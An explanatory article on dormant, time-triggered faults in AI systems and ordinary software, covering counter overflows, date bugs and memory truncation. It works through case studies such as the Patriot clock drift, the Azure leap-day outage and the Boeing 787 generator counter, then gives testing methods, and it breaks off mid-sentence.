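# Dormant time-triggered behaviour changes in long-running AI systems: how to look for them, test for them and watch for them

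## What a dormant, time-triggered change is

A dormant, time-triggered change is a change in a running computer system's behaviour that appears without anyone altering the system at that moment. Its cause is present from the beginning or builds up during use, but has no effect until some condition is met, such as a calendar date, a full disk, the ten-thousandth transaction or a request unlike any before it. Programmers have dealt with such changes in ordinary software for decades. AI systems can have them too, because a deployed model runs inside ordinary software, and can also have a few kinds specific to AI.

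A large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, consists mainly of weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Once its developer stops changing them, the model is frozen. A frozen model given the same text on day 1 and on day 300 computes the same scores for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), apart from rounding differences. The weights contain no clock and no count of requests served. It can therefore seem paradoxical at first that a system built on a frozen model could behave differently on day 300.

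The answer is that the model is one component among many. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, define the total state of a system as its computation, communication, stored information, interconnection and physical condition taken together. The weights are one part of the stored information. One can write the system's reply at time $t$ as

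$$y_t = F(\theta,\; x_t,\; m_t,\; e_t)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x_t$ for the request plus any text that other programs add to it, $m_t$ for stored data such as notes and logs, and $e_t$ for the condition of the serving software, meaning the programs, drivers and caches that load the model, feed it requests and return its output. Only $\theta$ lacks a subscript $t$.

### How time gets into a system with a fixed model

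In an invented example, a retailer starts using a customer-service agent on 1 March. An agent is a model that carries out tasks over many steps using tools and often a memory store. This one has a frozen model, a tool for looking up orders and a memory file it adds notes to. It handles 120 conversations a day, and for a year nobody changes the model or the code around it.

The simplest way for an AI system to receive the date is as text. Suppose a program inserts today's date into every request, and the agent uses it to check whether a return is within the 30-day limit. Both this date and the dates in the order records give the day and month but no year. This causes no problems from March to December. On 3 January, a customer asks to return a kettle bought two weeks earlier, on 20 December. If the agent reads both dates as falling in the same year, the purchase appears to be 351 days in the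 future, and the agent may refuse the refund.

Counters also act as clocks, because they advance with use. The retailer's software numbers each conversation and stores the number in a 16-bit field with a maximum value of 32,767. At 120 conversations a day, the field reaches that maximum on 29 November, day 274, and the next conversation gets the number −32,768. Engineers call this a counter wrap. When a customer returns, the software fetches the conversation with the highest number, assuming it is the latest. If a customer wrote in October, wrote again on 1 December and comes back on 3 December, the software fetches the October conversation, and the model, though working correctly, bases its answer on the wrong one.

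Then there is state that piles up. The memory file grows by 1,000 tokens a day, and the software passes the model only the newest 150,000. On 29 July, day 151, the oldest lines begin to fall away, among them a note that a supervisor wrote on the first morning: no refunds on sofas after assembly. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, put the general mechanism in one line,

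$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, H_t; \theta)$$

where the next memory $M_{t+1}$ depends on the present memory $M_t$, on the dialogue $H_t$ of the latest session, and on a rule $U$ for writing things down. Here $\theta$ covers the settings of the memory system, including whichever model writes the notes. All of those can stay fixed while $M$ moves a long way. Logs and caches in the serving software accumulate in the same manner, with no language model involved at all.

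The world can also change while the system stays the same. In June the retailer starts to sell electric bicycles, and customers ask about shipping batteries, which the agent's training and tests did not cover. In September the courier ends Saturday collections, but the agent keeps promising them. The first is a change in $P(x)$, the mix of inputs, and the second is a change in $P(y \mid x)$, the right answer to a given input. Both are forms of distribution shift over time. The resulting loss of performance is more commonly called "model drift", and Stanford HAI's *What is Model Drift?* lists changes in user behaviour, market conditions and seasonality among its causes. The term is slightly misleading, because the model itself has not changed. Seasonality matters because a seasonal shift can come and go without anyone repairing anything.

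Finally, long use exposes an agent to combinations of conditions that short use is likely to miss. Suppose an agent mishandles a partial refund paid in store credit when the customer has two merged accounts and the order database is in its nightly backup, and that this combination occurs at random in one conversation in 20,000. A trial of 500 conversations before launch has about a 2.5 per cent chance of including it. Over a year of service, or 43,800 conversations, the chance is about 89 per cent, and it passes one half around day 116. Time matters here only because more conversations give the combination more chances to occur, but if the first complaint arrives around day 116, it will look as if the agent worked for four months and then broke.

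### Fault, error, failure

People use "bug", "error" and "failure" loosely, which obscures the delay between them, and that delay is what matters most here. Avižienis and colleagues define a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's total state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the established or supposed cause of an error. A fault is active when it produces an error and dormant otherwise. A dormant fault becomes active through an activation pattern, which is an input that reaches the faulty component. Time can be such an input, since the paper lists it, along with GPS, among the information sources that a system's infrastructure supplies.

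In the kettle case, the fault is the missing year, present from 1 March. The trigger, or activation pattern, is a pair of dates on either side of New Year. The error is a wrong interval in the agent's working, and the failure is the refusal that the customer reads. The chain repeats between components because one component's failure is an external fault for the next. When the conversation counter fails, the history it selects is an external fault for the model, and the customer sees the effect in the model's answer.

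In the sofa note, there is one wait before the fault causes an error and another before anyone notices the error. The fault, a rule that discards old lines whatever they contain, is dormant until 29 July. From that day the memory file lacks a line it should have, which is an error. Suppose nobody asks about an assembled sofa until 14 September. For those 47 days the error is present but unnoticed, which Avižienis and colleagues call latent. Many engineers also say "latent fault" for a fault that is still dormant. Someone who goes by the date of the first complaint will look for a cause in mid-September and miss it, because the error began in July.

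Some errors never become failures. The faulty part of the state may not be needed, or something may overwrite it first. Redundancy can also prevent a failure, even if nobody designed it to. A language model provides a good deal of this undesigned redundancy. Given "20 December" and "3 January", it may well infer that a new year has begun and grant the refund. This helps the customer but makes the fault harder to find, because it now causes failures in only some conversations.

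Distribution shift fits the scheme less neatly. When the courier stopped its Saturday collections, no part of the agent broke. The definitions still cover this case, because a service can also fail when its specification did not adequately describe what the system was for, and one kind of specification fault is an omission in the description of the environment. The dormant fault is then the unwritten assumption that collection days will not change. Whether to call this a fault of the agent is partly a matter of judgement, and the paper accepts that failures can be "subjective and disputable". The practical difference is that reading the code would not reveal this fault.

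Someone can also plant a date-dependent change on purpose, in code or by training. Avižienis and colleagues classify faults that people introduce to do harm separately from accidental ones.

### Bugs that repeat and bugs that do not

A second classification sorts faults by how easily the failure can be reproduced. A Bohrbug, named after Niels Bohr's simple model of the atom, causes a failure every time someone repeats the same steps. With a Mandelbug, named after the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot, repeating the steps does not always reproduce the failure. *Rethinking Software Fault Tolerance* (Trivedi, Grottke and Lopez, 2024) defines Mandelbugs as faults whose activation, or whose path from error to failure, depends on the system environment, which includes the operating system, other programs on the machine and the order in which events occur. Aging-related bugs are Mandelbugs that make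 failures more frequent the longer a program runs, either because errors accumulate inside it or because the running time itself affects how often the fault becomes active.

Avižienis and colleagues list the usual forms of this software aging: memory leaks, threads that never end, unreleased file locks, corrupted data, fragmented storage and accumulated rounding errors. Researchers have studied software aging for nearly three decades but have turned to AI systems only very recently, according to *Characterizing Software Aging in GPU-Based LLM Serving Systems* (2026). Zhu and colleagues apply the term to an agent's memory. They distinguish aging that worsens as state accumulates from aging that a particular event triggers, such as a revised fact or a replacement of the model that maintains the memory.

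The classes matter because ordinary testing works against Bohrbugs but is "considerably less suitable" for Mandelbugs (Grottke, Kim and colleagues, 2016, *Recovery from Software Failures Caused by Mandelbugs*). Avižienis and colleagues judge that most faults left in large, complex software after development are of this harder kind, because they depend on intricate combinations of internal state and outside requests.

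Some time-triggered faults, though, are easy to reproduce. The conversation counter misbehaves whenever the stored number passes 32,767, and the memory file drops the sofa note whenever it reaches its limit. Both are Bohrbugs once the steps to reproduce them include the count or the file. They seem random only to someone who repeats the customer's words without that stored state. The missing year is nearly as regular, because the model can infer the wrong interval every January, though it may not always do so. The backup-minute refund is a real Mandelbug, because it depends on which of two programs reaches the order record first.

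### Three things that look the same from outside

A retailer that rents its model over the internet may see behaviour change overnight because the provider changed something. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) explain in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that a model's public name refers to a service made up of weights, hidden instructions, filters, settings, hardware and serving software, and that the provider can change any of these while keeping the name. Between March and May 2026, they repeatedly sent one fixed request to six OpenAI model names and collected 69,600 values of a "system fingerprint", a label that OpenAI attached to replies to identify the configuration behind them. No name had a stable fingerprint, not even those that include a date, which users take to be fixed versions. The most common value for each name made up between 7.2 and 18.8 per cent of its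 replies.

A changed fingerprint does not prove changed behaviour, and OpenAI has never published exactly what the fingerprint means. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) checked the output itself, querying 189 endpoints (a model as one provider offers it) every hour for more than four months. They flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights are public, and none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Those 19 included the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, for which Ristea and Mavroudis later counted 129 fingerprints. The comparison is loose, because the two periods do not overlap and the threshold for a flag was strict. Still, it suggests that much of what changes behind a model's name leaves the output roughly the same.

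In principle, a provider's change differs from a dormant one because somebody made it at the time, but from outside the two can be very hard to tell apart. Chauvin and colleagues mention that a provider might switch to lighter models at peak hours, and the renter would then see a fault that recurs at those hours. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, deals with providers that send only a fraction of requests to a cheaper model. A customer could easily mistake the effect for a fault triggered by a rare combination of inputs. Someone who has only a model's name therefore cannot assume that the model is frozen.

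Random variation is the next thing to rule out. Language models usually draw each token by lot. If token $i$ has score $z_i$, its probability at a setting $T$, called the temperature, is

$$P(i, T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Even as $T$ approaches zero and the highest-scoring token takes all the probability, the choice does not become fixed in practice, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* pointed out in 2025. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Serving software processes many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can alter the order of addition. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) notes that the computation can therefore be deterministic for a given batch and still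 depend on which batch a request lands in. Where two tokens have almost equal scores, a difference in the last digit can reverse their ranking, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains, and two replies to the same prompt may differ from that token on.

Such variation scatters replies around a stable average. When Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" for two weeks, the log probabilities of the possible next tokens fluctuated around steady averages. A time-triggered change shifts the average, so a single odd reply on day 300 is very weak evidence of one. However, Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by Simon Willison, attributes most of the variation to varying server load, which tends to follow the working day. Numerical effects alone might therefore produce a daily pattern, without any date-dependent fault.

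The last candidate is a fault introduced by a new release. Avižienis and colleagues count every modification during a system's working life as maintenance, and maintenance as a form of development, so any update can introduce faults. When behaviour changes within an hour of an update, it is natural to suspect the update, but a release can also introduce a fault that stays dormant for months. Had the retailer introduced the yearless date format in a June update, the refusals would still have begun in January, and its engineers would probably have spent the first week of the year checking December's changes. Updates can also hide faults that appear only after a long run, because installing one usually restarts the program, which clears leaked memory and resets uptime to zero. A team that releases every week may not find out how its software behaves in a fifth week of continuous running until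 releases pause for a holiday.

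## How such faults have been found in ordinary software

The retailer's engineers could have worked out in March that their conversation counter would fail at the end of November. A counter that starts at zero and advances at a steady rate wraps after a time

$$T = \frac{N}{r}$$

where $N$ is the number of values it can hold from zero upwards and $r$ is the number of ticks per second. A counter of $n$ bits has $N = 2^n$ if it holds no negative numbers, and $N = 2^{n-1}$ if it sets one bit aside for the sign.

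Windows 95, Microsoft's operating system for home and office computers, counted the milliseconds since start-up in a 32-bit field without a sign:

$$T = \frac{2^{32}}{1000} \approx 4{,}294{,}967 \text{ seconds} \approx 49.7 \text{ days}$$

A machine left running for about seven weeks reportedly stopped responding, and Microsoft issued a patch. The fault is said to have gone unnoticed for years, which is plausible because few desktop computers in the 1990s ran that long without a restart.

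The same sum with other numbers fits a fault in the Boeing 787 airliner, in the units that control its electrical generators:

$$T = \frac{2^{31}}{100} \approx 21{,}474{,}836 \text{ seconds} \approx 248.6 \text{ days}$$

The design of the counter here is a guess from the arithmetic. When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, described the fault in the Federal Register (2015), it gave only the period, 248 days. A signed 32-bit counter of hundredths of a second fits that period, but so does an unsigned 32-bit counter that ticks 200 times a second. An engineer who knows only how long a machine ran before it failed can use this arithmetic to narrow down the possible counter designs, but not to determine which one the machine uses.

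| Counter | Unit | Time to wrap |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, no sign | millisecond | 49.7 days |
| 32-bit, signed | hundredth of a second | 248.6 days |
| 16-bit, signed | hour | 3 years 270 days |
| 32-bit, signed | second | 68 years |
| 64-bit, signed | nanosecond | 292 years |

Each extra bit doubles the time before a counter wraps, so a 64-bit counter usually outlasts the machine. But the formula helps only someone who already knows the counter exists. The faults below were found in other ways, some of them very costly.

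### Found by failure in use

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot anti-missile battery guarding the air base there did not engage the Scud. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), traced the failure to the way the battery's computer handled time.

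When a Patriot's radar detected a possible Scud, the software calculated an area of sky, called the range gate, where the object should appear next, and ignored everything outside it. That calculation required the time as a number with a fractional part, but the system's clock counted time in whole tenths of a second. The computer's 24-bit registers limited how precisely it could convert the count.

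One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. Its binary expansion, 0.000110011001100…, never ends, so the computer had to cut it off. GAO does not print the stored value, but cutting the expansion after 23 binary places reproduces the time errors in its table. The error per tick is then

$$\varepsilon = \frac{1}{10} - \frac{838{,}860}{2^{23}} = \frac{0.8}{2^{23}} \approx 0.000000095 \text{ seconds}$$

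and 100 hours contain 3,600,000 ticks:

$$3{,}600{,}000 \times \varepsilon \approx 0.343 \text{ seconds}$$

GAO put the error at 0.3433 seconds, which shifted the range gate by about 687 metres because a Scud travels so fast. The shift was 7 metres after one hour, 55 after eight hours and 137 after twenty, by which point the target lay outside the gate. The fault was active from the first minute, and its effect grew in proportion to the running time, without any counter wrapping or any resource leaking or filling up.

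To predict a position, the software needs the time elapsed since the last detection, which it finds by subtracting one time from another. If it had converted both times in the same way, nearly all of the error would have cancelled. GAO does not explain why the software converted them differently.

The Army had good evidence of the fault two weeks before the attack. Israeli crews had attached data recorders to their Patriots, while US commanders had decided against recorders for fear that they might shut the system down. On 11 February the Army's Patriot office received Israeli data that showed the range gate shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours of continuous running. Officials there knew that the system could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50 per cent. Since the shift grows in proportion to time, a one-line sum gives the limit:

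$$8 \text{ hours} \times \frac{50}{20} = 20 \text{ hours}$$

According to GAO, the Army did not use the data to work this out. Officials assumed that the Israeli case was unusual and that other crews did not run their batteries for eight hours at a stretch. They changed the software to compensate for the error and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users that "very long run times" could cause a shift, but did not say how long was too long. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, about five times the limit, when the Scud arrived. The corrected software reached Dhahran the next day.

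Until then, restarting the system would have been enough. A restart took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. Crews had no obvious reason to do it, because the Army had designed the Patriot to move often and run for only a few hours in one place. In Saudi Arabia the batteries stayed in fixed positions and could reach within a day a limit that had hardly mattered in the original plan. After the war, the Army ran an endurance test to check that long run times caused no other problems.

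A fault tied to the calendar gives no such gradual warning. At midnight UTC on 29 February 2012, Windows Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, began to fail in data centres around the world. Microsoft's *Summary of Windows Azure Service Disruption on Feb 29th 2012* (2012) traces the failure to an error in date arithmetic. Azure's customers rent virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software, many to a physical server. When a new virtual machine starts, a program inside it called the guest agent creates a security certificate valid for one year. The agent calculated the expiry date by adding one to the current year. On leap day that gave 29 February 2013, which does not exist, so the agent could not create the certificate and stopped.

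Azure's repair system then spread the failures to other servers. A second program on the physical server waited 25 minutes for a message from the guest agent, restarted the virtual machine and waited again. After three failures it treated the hardware as broken, on the assumption that a working agent would have reported an error. The management software took the server out of use and moved its virtual machines to healthy ones. Each virtual machine started up there, tried to create a certificate expiring on 29 February 2013, and failed in the same way. At 01:15 UTC, three 25-minute waits after midnight, the first clusters (groups of about a thousand servers) reached the limit on faulty servers at which the software stops automatic repairs and alerts human operators.

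Virtual machines that were already running had their certificates, so the fault did not affect them until they restarted. But Microsoft was installing an update across many clusters that evening, and those clusters were creating new virtual machines while the fault was active. Alarms on the updating clusters also alerted staff to the problem early. Developers identified the bug at 02:38 UTC, and seventeen minutes later Microsoft stopped customers everywhere from starting or changing applications, a step it had never taken before.

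The fix was small, and most clusters had it by early afternoon UTC. In seven clusters, the engineers rushed and sent a repaired package to every server at once. They had tried it on only one machine and had not checked that the virtual machines there could still reach the network. One component in the package was too new to work with the others, so every virtual machine in those clusters lost its network connection, including those that the leap-day fault had not affected.

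Microsoft did not explain why its tests had missed the bug, and promised only better testing and code analysis for time-related errors. The tests probably missed it because a test that uses the real date can fail on only one day in 1,461. The fault was perfectly repeatable, a Bohrbug, for anyone who set the clock to 29 February. It would also have disappeared by itself at the next midnight and not returned for four years, which makes this kind of fault easy to leave in place. TechRadar's *Some major tech firms still can't program their software* reported that leap-day faults on 29 February 2024 affected products from the software companies Citrix and Sophos and put self-service petrol pumps across New Zealand out of action for more than ten hours. Citrix advised its customers to change the date on their systems by hand.

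### Found in the laboratory

The 787 fault is the encouraging case, because Boeing found it in a laboratory and the FAA mentions no aircraft that had lost power. After 248 days of continuous power, a counter inside each generator control unit overflowed and the unit went into failsafe mode, which stopped its generator from supplying power. Although an airliner has other generators if one fails, the FAA explained in the Federal Register that if crews had powered up the four main control units at the same time, all four would go into failsafe mode at once. The aircraft would then lose all of its alternating current, whether it was parked or landing.

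The FAA treated the matter as urgent, skipping the usual public comment period and making its directive effective on the day of publication, 1 May 2015. Operators had to switch off all electrical power on each aircraft at least once every 120 days, which the FAA estimated would take one hour's work and cost $85. It did not explain why it chose 120 days, but the interval leaves a sensible margin, because an aircraft that missed one power-off would still reach the next, at 240 days, a week before the overflow.

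The FAA did not explain in its directive how the laboratory reached the 248th day. The method matters because waiting takes more than eight months, while setting the counter close to its limit takes minutes but requires someone to suspect it first. The FAA also did not explain why earlier tests of the 787 had not caught the overflow. Ordinary flying would have been a poor test as well, because an aircraft never reaches 248 days of continuous power if its ground crew cuts the power every few months.

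Switching the power off kept the counter from reaching its limit but did not fix the fault. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) required new software that fixed it permanently. Airlines had twelve months from 20 November 2018 to install the software in all six control units on each affected aircraft, which took about five hours' work, and could then stop the repeated power-offs. Boeing had published its first instructions for the installation in December 2015. Some aircraft may therefore have relied on scheduled power-offs instead of a repair for as long as four and a half years.

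### Found by a supplier, across a fleet

A solid-state drive counts the hours it has been in use, and turning it off does not reset the count. In 2019 Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which sells servers and storage, warned customers that certain drives would fail at 32,768 hours. The drives' manufacturer had reportedly told HPE of the defect. The cause was probably an overflow, because 32,768 is $2^{15}$, the count at which the retailer's 16-bit conversation counter overflowed. A drive reaches that count after 3 years, 270 days and 8 hours of use.

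No manufacturer can run a new product for almost four years before selling it, so an ordinary test would have ended far too early to find the fault. A large population of drives in service works as a much longer test. The oldest drives reach the limit first, and if several fail at the same age, a company that receives reports from many customers can notice the pattern while most drives are still working. A customer with a dozen drives bought in the same week may get no warning before losing all twelve. HPE released an update to the drives' internal software, which owners had to install before their drives reached the limit. Drives that had already failed, and the data on them, reportedly could not be recovered.

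### Found when a date code outgrew its type

On 1 January 2022 email stopped moving through Microsoft Exchange servers that many organisations ran on their own premises. Their malware scanner identified its updates by a number built from the date, with two digits each for the year, month and day and four for a serial number. The first update of 2022 was therefore 2201010001. The software tried to store this in a signed 32-bit integer, a type of number whose largest value is

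$$2^{31} - 1 = 2{,}147{,}483{,}647$$

The attempt failed, the scanner did not work, and messages waited in queues.

The update numbers jumped past the limit at the start of 2022 rather than climbing steadily towards it. The highest number that the scheme could produce in 2021 was 2112319999, which fits, and every number from 2022 onwards was too large. A programmer could have calculated the date of the failure on the day the scheme was chosen, but a test with the current update would have passed every day through the end of 2021. As a stopgap, Microsoft reportedly gave the replacement update a number beginning 211233, as if the date were 33 December 2021. The failure did not depend on how long a server had been running, and a restart alone could not have helped.

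### A latent defect with no clock in it

Some faults that lie dormant for months are triggered by something other than a date. On 12 November 2026, a defect in Windows disabled many of the servers that connect users to Microsoft 365, the company's online office software. Email through Exchange Online was affected most, for almost 24 hours. The immediate cause was lock contention. A lock lets only one part of a program use shared data at a time, and under heavy load so many parts were waiting for the same lock that the server stopped responding.

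ETV Bharat's *Hidden Soft Error, Heavy Load Among 3 Factors Caused Microsoft Outage* (2026) reproduces a statement of 16 November in which Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice-president, gave the history of the defect. It came from a fix written specially for these gateway servers. Microsoft began installing the fix in July, extended it around the world over several weeks, and saw no problem for more than three months. Its load tests had missed the defect because they used a different mix of traffic and ran mostly on weaker machines with fewer processor cores. The contention is worse on newer machines, which have more cores.

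The final account, Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), lists three conditions that together triggered the defect. Maintenance had reduced available capacity, traffic from the Teams chat and meeting service had moved onto the gateways that serve Exchange Online, and North American use was at its daily peak. None of these is a date, a length of uptime or a full counter. Microsoft considers that, without the defect, the combination would have been within normal operating limits.

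On Microsoft's account, then, the passage of time did not cause the failure. The same load on the same machines would presumably have caused it in August, and a load test with the right hardware and traffic could have revealed the problem before the July release. The calendar mattered only slightly, because heavy use comes at certain hours of the working day. An investigator of such a failure can usefully ask what a restart the previous evening would have done. At Dhahran it would have given the battery another twenty hours of adequate tracking, but in November 2026 it would have changed nothing that Microsoft names as a cause.

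The two Microsoft accounts differ on why nearly 14 per cent of the servers were unavailable. Lamanna attributed this to "an unrelated issue from the previous day", while the final report gives planned maintenance as the cause. If maintenance was the cause, the coincidence was more predictable, because engineers know their maintenance schedule in advance and could have avoided a large transfer of traffic at the same time.

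Teams had moved to the shared gateways at 01:07 UTC, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), and the disruption began about fifteen hours later. As servers stopped, the traffic system sent their users to the remaining ones, which then stopped under the added load. The defect appeared across the fleet in less than two hours, and at the worst point more than 80 per cent of servers were unresponsive. Microsoft normally partitions the gateways to keep problems from spreading, but another fault stopped the partitioning from working.

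The repair also took longer because the defect had been dormant for months. Lamanna acknowledged that Microsoft's usual tools for undoing a change could not quickly remove one that had been in place since the summer, and servers that came back met the waiting traffic and stopped again. Engineers had to take each server out of service, restart it, install the correction, restart it again and then return it to use. The planned improvements described in Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) are mostly meant to limit the spread of such a failure through smaller zones, divided capacity and a different response when Teams traffic has to move, and they would not make the next latent defect easier to find.

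Microsoft told reporters that AI and agents had not caused the outage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?*. The outage still affected AI products. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* reported errors in the connectors through which OpenAI's and Anthropic's assistants use Microsoft 365, and Anthropic's tools for mail, calendar and search failed on many requests. An agent that depended on these tools would have started behaving differently that afternoon even though its model, memory and code had not changed.

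### Short tests, restarts and identical units

Finding most of these faults would have required a longer test than anyone would normally run. A two-week soak test (a long run under realistic load) would have exposed the Patriot's drift on the first day. But it would have ended five weeks too early to catch the fault in Windows 95, almost eight months too early for the 787 and more than three and a half years too early for the drives. Finding the two calendar faults depended less on the test's length than on whether it included the right day. A test for the Microsoft 365 defect might have run for a year and found nothing if the machines had too few cores.

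Restarts hid some of the faults by resetting the count that triggered them. The Patriot's clock, the Windows millisecond counter and the counter in the 787 all went back to zero when the power went off, so frequent restarts kept them from reaching their limits. Software updates also reset the Patriot's clock, because the Army changed the software six times during the conflict and each change meant shutting a battery down for at least an hour or two. The FAA's 120-day rule used planned restarts to get this effect deliberately. Some NVIDIA systems used for AI work have also reportedly hung after about 66 days of uptime. Restarts don't hide faults triggered by a drive's total hours or by the date, because they reset neither.

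Having several copies of a component protects against failures that are independent. If each of four control units had one chance in a thousand of failing on a given day, and the failures had nothing to do with one another, all four would fail on the same day with probability

$$\left(\frac{1}{1000}\right)^4 = 10^{-12}$$

If all four units have the same counter and start at the same time, the probability that they all fail on day 248 is close to 1. Starting them on different days would spread out the failures, as would bringing drives into service in different months. Staggered starts don't help with a calendar fault, because every server in Azure reached 29 February at the same moment.

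Spare copies also do not help when the repair system moves work from a failed unit to another with the same defect. Azure did this with virtual machines in 2012, and Microsoft 365 did it with user traffic in 2026. In the 2026 failure, Teams, SharePoint and the Office applications recovered early because they could switch to a second gateway system of a different design, which Microsoft maintains alongside the one that failed. Exchange Online could not switch, so its users had to wait for the repair.

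## Listing an AI system's clocks and counters and testing them early

An engineer can apply the wrap formula only to counters they know about, so they start checking an AI system by listing everything in it that reads a clock, counts something or expires. They then work out when each item will reach its limit and run a test that makes it reach that limit early.

### Drawing up the list

Working through the system one layer at a time makes it harder to forget a component. At the bottom are the chips and their drivers, the programs through which an operating system controls a device. Most large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), and each GPU keeps many running totals. NVIDIA's *Field Value Enums*, a reference page from the company that makes most of these chips, lists one for energy use, in millijoules since the driver last loaded. A 64-bit field can hold that total for longer than any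 chip will last. But suppose a monitoring script copies it into an unsigned 32-bit field. For a chip that draws 1,000 watts, or a million millijoules a second,

$$T = \frac{2^{32}}{10^6} \approx 4{,}295 \text{ seconds} \approx 72 \text{ minutes}$$

and the graph of energy use drops to zero every 72 minutes. The list therefore has to cover the copies of a counter as well as the original.

Counters can also be wrong without reaching a limit. Dell's *NVIDIA H100 GPU nvidia-smi output reports incorrect aggregate SRAM correctable value* describes a GPU whose total of corrected memory errors read 18,446,744,073,709,551,615. Dell attributes this to a miscalculation. The number is $2^{64}-1$, which is how an unsigned 64-bit field displays −1, so the software may have subtracted one from a total of zero.

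The serving software that runs on the chips numbers its requests, counts tokens and gives each request a time limit. Caches discard entries after a set period, and queues have a maximum length. Certificates, which programs use to prove their identity to each other, have expiry dates, as do licences and many access keys. Scheduled jobs often run on local time. An agent usually has a maximum number of steps per task and a maximum memory size. A data feed, such as a courier's timetable or a list of public holidays, may end on 31 December.

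For each item, the engineer writes down the present value, the limit, the rate, what should happen at the limit and what resets the count. People tend to leave out the reset, which needs to be specific because "restart" can mean several things. One participant in *Nvidia-smi hangs indefinitely after ~66 days*, an online discussion that tosh started, described office computers whose security chips failed every few months. Rebooting or shutting down the computer didn't help because the chip still had power, so someone had to unplug it. A power cut once restarted all the chips at the same time, and 49 days and a few hours later every machine failed together. Nobody has confirmed the story, but the period matches the time a 32-bit count of milliseconds takes to overflow.

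### Searching the code

Documents and interviews miss the counters that everyone has forgotten, so the engineer also searches the source code for narrow integer types, two-digit years, the constants 365 and 86,400 (the seconds in a day), and any line that adds one to a year, such as the one in Azure's guest agent. The engineer also checks comparisons between two times, because an ordinary "greater than" gives wrong results near the point where a counter wraps around.

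Suppose an unsigned 32-bit tick counter stands at 4,294,967,200, which is 96 ticks short of wrapping, and a program wants to wait for up to 200 ticks. It adds 200 to get a deadline, and the sum wraps round to 104. If the program checks whether the present time is greater than the deadline, the answer is yes, and it gives up at once. The safe method is to subtract one time from the other and look at the sign of the result:

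$$4{,}294{,}967{,}200 - 104 = 4{,}294{,}967{,}096 \equiv -200 \pmod{2^{32}}$$

The difference is −200 when read as a signed number, so the deadline is still 200 ticks away. This works as long as the two times are less than half the counter's range apart.

Linux, the operating system on most AI servers, has had many faults of this kind. In February 2003, in *use 64 bit jiffies*, Schmielau posted corrections for drivers that controlled devices such as serial ports, telephone lines and amateur radio equipment. ("Jiffies" is the Linux name for the ticks and for the counter that holds them.) Denis Vlasenko, another participant in the thread, said Schmielau hunted these bugs regularly but was "outnumbered by buggy driver authors". The faulty comparison appears in at least four forms in the patch. Sometimes the counter comes first and sometimes the deadline, and one driver adds the waiting time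 inside the comparison. A text search for one form would have missed the others. Text searches also cannot find a tick count copied into a variable with an unrelated name, or anything in a component that comes without source code.

### Working out the dates

Many of the counters on the list will already be running. If a counter stands at $c$, has the limit $L$ and advances by $r$ a day, the time left is

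$$T = \frac{L - c}{r}$$

Counters of events also speed up when the business grows. If the daily rate grows continuously at a rate $g$, the time left is

$$T = \frac{1}{g} \ln\left(1 + \frac{g\,(L-c)}{r}\right)$$

Suppose the retailer runs a language model on its own servers and starts them at midnight on 1 March 2027. The serving software keeps a running total of all tokens in a signed 32-bit field, and the total grows by 2.4 million a day. If traffic stays steady, the field overflows after 895 days. If traffic doubles every year, $g$ is $\ln 2 / 365$, or about 0.0019 a day, and the field overflows after 523 days. The table gives ten entries from the retailer's list in date order, assuming that nobody restarts anything.

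| Item | Limit | Date reached | Early test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup of the order database, daily at 01:30 British time | A clock change | 28 March 2027 | Run the scheduler under a false clock |
| Request timer, unsigned 32-bit milliseconds | 49.7 days of uptime | 19 April 2027 | Start the timer one minute below its limit |
| Counter in the GPUs' built-in software | About 66.5 days of uptime | 6 May 2027 | None from outside; check the version |
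| Certificate for the order database | 90 days | 30 May 2027 | Issue a one-hour certificate and keep the agent running |
| Agent's memory file | 150,000 tokens | 29 July 2027 | Fill the file almost to the limit, then ask about the oldest note |
| Conversation number, signed 16-bit | 32,767 | 29 November 2027 | Start the count at 32,760 |
| Courier's timetable | Ends on 31 December 2027 | 1 January 2028 | Supply a timetable that ended yesterday |
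| Licence for the search software | 365 days | 29 February 2028 | Run the licence check under a false clock |
| Total of tokens, signed 32-bit | 2,147,483,647 | 11 August 2029, or a year earlier with growth | Start the total 10,000 below its limit |
| Agent's steps per task | 50 | No fixed date | Lower the limit to five |

Eight of the nine dates fall in the first year, but a two-week trial before launch would reach none of them. A renewal program may replace the certificate file on disk on time while the agent keeps using the old copy in its memory, in which case everything looks correct until the old copy expires. The test therefore has to leave the agent running.

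### Starting a counter just below its limit

The developers of Linux use this method on every machine that boots. In the older Linux versions then on most servers, the tick counter took more than 400 days to wrap, and users had reported machines that hung when it did. Vlasenko argued in the same thread that the counter should wrap within five minutes of boot, with no option to turn this off, so that driver authors would run into their own bugs. Schmielau posted the change on 16 February 2003 under the title *make jiffies wrap 5 min after boot*. At 1,000 ticks a second, the counter starts at

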